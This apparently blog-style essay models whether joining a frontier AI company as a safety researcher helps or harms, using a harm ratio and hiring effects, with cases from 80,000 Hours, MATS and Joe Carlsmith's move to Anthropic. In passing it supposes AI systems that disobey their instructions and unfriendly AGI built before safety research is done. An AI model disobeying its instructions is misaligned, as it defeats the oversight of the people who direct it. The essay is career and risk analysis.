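Nobody has measured *h*. Kidd gave one of the few explicit guesses in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023). MATS trains researchers who want to work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and critics had accused such programmes of sending people into capabilities work. Kidd replied that one additional typical MATS scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers, which puts *h* between 0.1 and 0.2. Someone at MATS later suggested that one safety researcher might offset closer to 100 capabilities researchers, which would put *h* at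 about 0.01.

Kidd gave two reasons for the estimate: safety research has more easy problems left, and most capabilities researchers do "pointless stuff like image generation". The second reason is weak here, because a frontier AI company would probably give its recruits more consequential work.

The sizes of the two fields provide another estimate of *h*. Suppose the chance of a good outcome depends on the ratio of safety work to capabilities work, and that the effect of a change is proportional to the percentage change in that ratio. With 600 safety researchers and 6,000 capabilities researchers, one more safety researcher raises the ratio by 1/600 of its value, and one more capabilities researcher lowers it by about 1/6,000. Ten capabilities researchers therefore cancel one safety researcher, and *h* is 0.1. In general, *h* under this assumption is the size of the safety field divided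 by the size of the capabilities field. The calculation includes diminishing returns, since each newcomer makes less difference in a larger field.

The 600 comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The 6,000 is roughly the number of authors who attended the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. An anonymous adviser quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) used the number to argue that one more capabilities researcher hardly matters.

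Both counts are rough. The 600 includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, far fewer than Glass.ai counted with its wider definition. The author worked from team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and called the numbers intuitive guesses. One commenter noticed that the author kept revising past estimates upwards and suggested that the true numbers might be 50% to 100% higher than the current estimates. If the true number is 1,200, *h* is 0.2.

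The capabilities field has also grown since 2021, by 30% to 40% a year according to another commenter, compared with 21% for technical safety. At 35% a year, 6,000 people in 2021 would have become about 20,000 in 2025, and *h* would be 0.03. But many NeurIPS authors have little to do with frontier models. If 3,000 people at the leading companies do most of the work that matters, *h* is 0.2 even with only 600 safety researchers.

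The field-size method also ignores how the relative sizes of the safety and capabilities fields may change. A single hire is most likely to matter if safety research narrowly succeeds or narrowly fails. In that situation, governments and companies may well end up employing far more people on safety than they do now. If the safety field eventually grows to half the size of the capabilities field, *h* is closer to 0.5.

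A more basic objection is that the ratio of safety to capabilities work may not be the only thing that matters. Even a hundred safety researchers for every capabilities researcher would be too few if someone built a dangerous system before anyone knew how to control it.

Gooen and Shovelain model this possibility in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (2015). They assume that a certain amount of research remains before someone can build AGI, and a certain amount before anyone knows how to make it friendly, meaning that it has values humans would favour. If the AGI research finishes first, the result is an unfriendly AI. The harm ratio depends on how much research remains in each field, not on how many people work in it. If 2,000 units of safety research and 200 units of AGI research remain, each unit of AGI research cancels ten units of safety research, so *h* is 10 when researchers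 are equally productive.

At that ratio, a salaried hire with an offset share of 0.9 causes a net loss of 0.78 years of safety research, and the famous hire in the table causes one of 3.1 years. The ordinary hire with an offset share of 0.5 still has a net benefit, even at a company with so much cash that paying the salary doesn't reduce capabilities work.

Gooen and Shovelain chose these numbers to illustrate the model, and its all-or-nothing outcome is a strong assumption. A commenter on their post called that assumption "the most controversial, and hopefully false" part of the paper. If people can still correct an AI system after building it, finishing the safety research late is less disastrous. Another commenter thought safety researchers might find a way to turn making AI friendly into an ordinary capabilities problem, and that finding it would take less work than building AGI. In that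 case, *h* could be below 1 until they found it.

The two methods differ by a factor of about 100 because they rest on different assumptions about how much work remains. Using field sizes makes sense for someone who has almost no idea how much safety or capabilities work is left. The threshold model is better for someone confident that much more safety work than capabilities work remains. Few people can justify that confidence with numbers, so a ratio of a few tenths seems a better starting point than 10, at least for those who think the research is useful.

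The harm ratio also depends on what the recruits do. 80,000 Hours thinks that training larger models speeds up progress towards dangerous AI the most. It thinks adapting finished models or building applications does so less, though good products attract investment that pays for more training. A recruit who joins a pretraining team (which runs the main, most expensive stage of training) may therefore do several times as much harm as one who improves a customer-service tool.

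Faster progress might reduce the risk in some cases. If the world's computing power keeps growing while AI research slows, researchers might later find a method that increases capabilities very quickly, leaving little time to adapt. 80,000 Hours mentions this possibility and adds that a responsible company might discourage less careful projects by moving faster. If either effect were large enough, *h* would be negative, and the recruits that safety researchers attract would count as a benefit.

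### When the research does no good

Some people reject the calculation because they think safety research at AI companies achieves almost nothing. One critic who advises software engineers on their careers always tells them not to work at a frontier AI company, mainly because, in the critic's view, most safety work there enables or excuses further scaling (building larger and more powerful models) without solving the hard problems. The critic praises some of the companies' research and would like more of it, all else being equal. But the companies put far more effort into capability than into safety, and the critic doubts that one more safety researcher would substantially improve the odds of a good outcome.

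Someone who thinks the research has no value cannot use the expression as it stands, because the harm ratio *h* divides the harm of capabilities work by the good of safety research and so becomes infinite. In units of capabilities work, the research term disappears and only −(*F* + *R*) is left. The ordinary salaried hire with an offset share of 0.5 would then have a value of 0.12, because the salary takes money away from capabilities. Few critics would recommend a useless job for that reason, and the benefit disappears if the company has spare cash.

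The research itself might also do harm. A comment on *Expected Impact of a Career in AI Safety* suggests that the field could give decision-makers a false sense of safety, partly because researchers are biased towards praising their colleagues and potential employers. If safety research persuades a government to allow a system it should have stopped, hiring a better researcher could make matters worse.

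We can allow for this by multiplying 1 − φ by *v*, the value of a year of this particular research compared with a typical year of useful safety research. Useless research has a *v* of zero, and misleading research has a negative *v*. If the research also speeds up capabilities, *v* falls by *h* times the years of direct capabilities work that would give the same speedup. For example, if a year of otherwise typical safety research speeds up capabilities as much as 0.3 years of direct capabilities work, *v* falls from 1 to 0.94 when *h* is 0.2, and to −2 when *h* is 10. Gooen and Shovelain make the same point about a friendly-AI paper that contains 0.3 papers' worth of AGI research.

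*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* applies this reasoning to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that helped make chatbots both better behaved and easier to sell. The post argues that the method is both safety work and capabilities work, and that it should be criticized for helping a lot with the kind of alignment companies need to sell a product but much less with preventing a superintelligence from killing everyone. 80,000 Hours agrees that the method probably sped up AI development, but guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance. They disagree about *v*, and would still disagree if nobody ever joined a company because of its reputation.

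Safety work on products probably has a lower *v* and a higher φ than work that tests new ideas. Staff who work on products fit known methods into models that a company is about to release, and the company would have an obvious commercial reason to pay for this even if it had not hired those particular people.

Recent events at OpenAI give critics some support. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the resignation of David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with major launches. Robinson said the AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. His reports may still have been useful, since outsiders could read them and object. But the critic's word "excuses" seems fair if a company changes nothing in response to a report and the report makes the launch look approved.

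### What the expression leaves out

The expression leaves out what the candidate and the fallback hire would do elsewhere. Suppose a candidate takes a job that the fallback hire would have done 90% as well. The candidate adds 0.1 years of research at the company, and the fallback hire goes to a university and produces 0.4 years there. But if the candidate would otherwise have produced 0.6 years at a charity, accepting the job reduces total research by 0.1 years. If *h* is 0.2, the budget and recruitment effects together change this result by only about 0.02 years.

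*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues that many of the people whom large organisations have only just decided to hire could do more good by starting groups that bring others into the field. The post's list of employers includes Anthropic's safety teams, the charities METR and Redwood Research, and the UK's AI Security Institute, so the argument would apply even if Anthropic did no capabilities work.

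A safety hire may also end up doing capabilities work. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety jobs try out for other roles. If each safety hire has a 10% chance of moving to capabilities within the year, a simple way to include this is to subtract 0.1 × (1 − φ + *h*). With φ at 0.5 and *h* at 0.2, the loss is 0.07 years of research, which is more than the budget and recruitment effects of most of the hires in the table at the same *h*.

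The expression also omits the good that safety staff do by objecting. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies is a real job now* (2026), argues that employees who protest or resign have achieved a lot for the effort involved, partly because the companies fear that their staff will come to see them as the bad guys. As an example of conduct worth protesting, he says Anthropic had been quietly circulating a draft federal bill. The bill would have let the government halt a model's training only if the commerce secretary took a detailed case to a single federal court, and any order would have expired after 45 days.

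Wiblin's argument and the recruiting claim both depend on whether researchers care about a company's safety record. If they do, good safety staff help the company recruit, and those staff gain power over it by threatening to leave. Otherwise both effects are weak. A critic who thinks *R* is large therefore has reason to think that protests by safety staff can be powerful, if the staff are willing to protest.

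### How 80,000 Hours weighs the jobs

80,000 Hours based its review of jobs at frontier AI companies on three surveys of people it considers experts, and updated it substantially in August 2024. Its overall verdict is "it's complicated". It thinks some jobs in safety research, governance and information security are probably among the most useful anywhere, because staff have access to better models, more computing power and the people who make decisions. It warns readers against taking most other jobs at these companies, including sales and fundraising, unless they are very confident that the company is a force for good.

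80,000 Hours thinks a person can reduce risk in a well-chosen job even at a company that increases it overall. In the expression, this means that 1 − φ can be larger than *h*(*F* + *R*) even when *h* is well above zero. This distinction between the job and the company is mostly about the direct effect of the work. The review discusses how safety research might speed up AI, but it does not treat the money a safety hire frees or the colleagues the hire attracts as separate downsides.

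80,000 Hours discusses whether someone else would do the job anyway, and doubts that this excuses harmful work, because a job offer is evidence that the candidate would do the work better than the next person, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that companies are short of talent. It concludes that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. It adds that there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would otherwise do it. The expression has no term for this objection.

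These doubts affect both φ and *R*. If good safety researchers are hard to replace, φ is lower and each hire adds more research. If good capabilities researchers are hard to replace, *R* is higher. If φ falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and *R* doubles to 0.04, *F* becomes −0.036, so the indirect effects almost cancel out, and the hire adds 0.3 years of research instead of 0.1. In this example, doubts about replaceability strengthen the case for an ordinary safety hire.

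However, replaceability matters for a safety job, because without some estimate of φ, a candidate cannot tell how much research they would add, let alone how they would affect the company's budget. The large number of applicants for safety jobs suggests a high φ, while 80,000 Hours says the best of these jobs can be very hard to fill. Both could be true if many junior applicants are promising but few people can lead a project.

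### Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years, explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) that he was joining Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. He thinks AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He also thinks a wiser world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to try to build it with current knowledge.

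He joined mainly for the job itself, for which he considers himself unusually well suited. In terms of the expression, he is claiming that φ is low. He also raises the objection that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions would not help much. He gives this objection some weight. If it is right, the work is less valuable and *v* is lower.

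Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it can do useful things that other companies are less likely to do, such as share evidence of danger or support good regulation. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he warns that this comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would do instead, and he is less sure of the answer than he would like. This is a dispute about *h*. If extra capabilities work at Anthropic makes the world safer, *h* is negative there, and a safety hire who attracts engineers does some additional good.

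Carlsmith says that Anthropic's overall effect is "not a decisive crux" for him, provided that his own work there would be good. He accepts that, to a first approximation, an employee of a harmful organisation should expect to strengthen whatever it does, but the employee's own work may do enough good to outweigh this. In the expression, *F* and *R* represent the extra strength the employee gives the company, and 1 − φ represents the employee's own work. For an ordinary salaried hire, *F* and *R* are small enough in most of the worked cases that Carlsmith's position is reasonable even for someone who thinks Anthropic is harmful.

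His reasoning is weaker for a famous hire. Carlsmith was already well known among people worried about AI risk, and he acknowledges that joining could signal more approval than he feels and lead people to trust the company too much. He published his criticisms partly to prevent this. Anyone who reads the whole post will learn that he disagrees with Anthropic on many points, but many people will hear only that he works there. This is a dispute about *R*, which the post could raise or lower. One commenter said Carlsmith's thoughtfulness made them feel good about the move, while another thought the post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic.

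People other than safety employees can improve a company's reputation too. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt objects that 80,000 Hours described the jobs on its board as "handpicked" and called Anthropic an "AI safety and research company". He thinks this made the companies look more careful than they were. If a trusted website's recommendation persuades engineers to apply, those recruits count toward the website's share of the reputational effect, and including them in a safety employee's *R* would count them twice.

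Carlsmith also thinks parts of the AI safety community have been "overly purist" about safety research that speeds up capabilities, though he sees arguments on both sides. That view is about *v*, but the expression does not include his other concerns. He worries that Anthropic employs too much of the field's talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company. He accepts that joining makes this slightly worse.

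Much of Carlsmith's uncertainty came from the choice between jobs. He says that if he leaves, it will most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere, not because he changed his mind about the ethics of working at an AI company. The critic who always advises engineers to refuse these jobs also recommends alternatives, mainly in policy and technical governance. A commenter on Carlsmith's post similarly argued that he could do more good by working for an international treaty to restrain Anthropic and its competitors. Someone could agree with Carlsmith about φ, *h*, *F* and *R* and still agree with the commenter.
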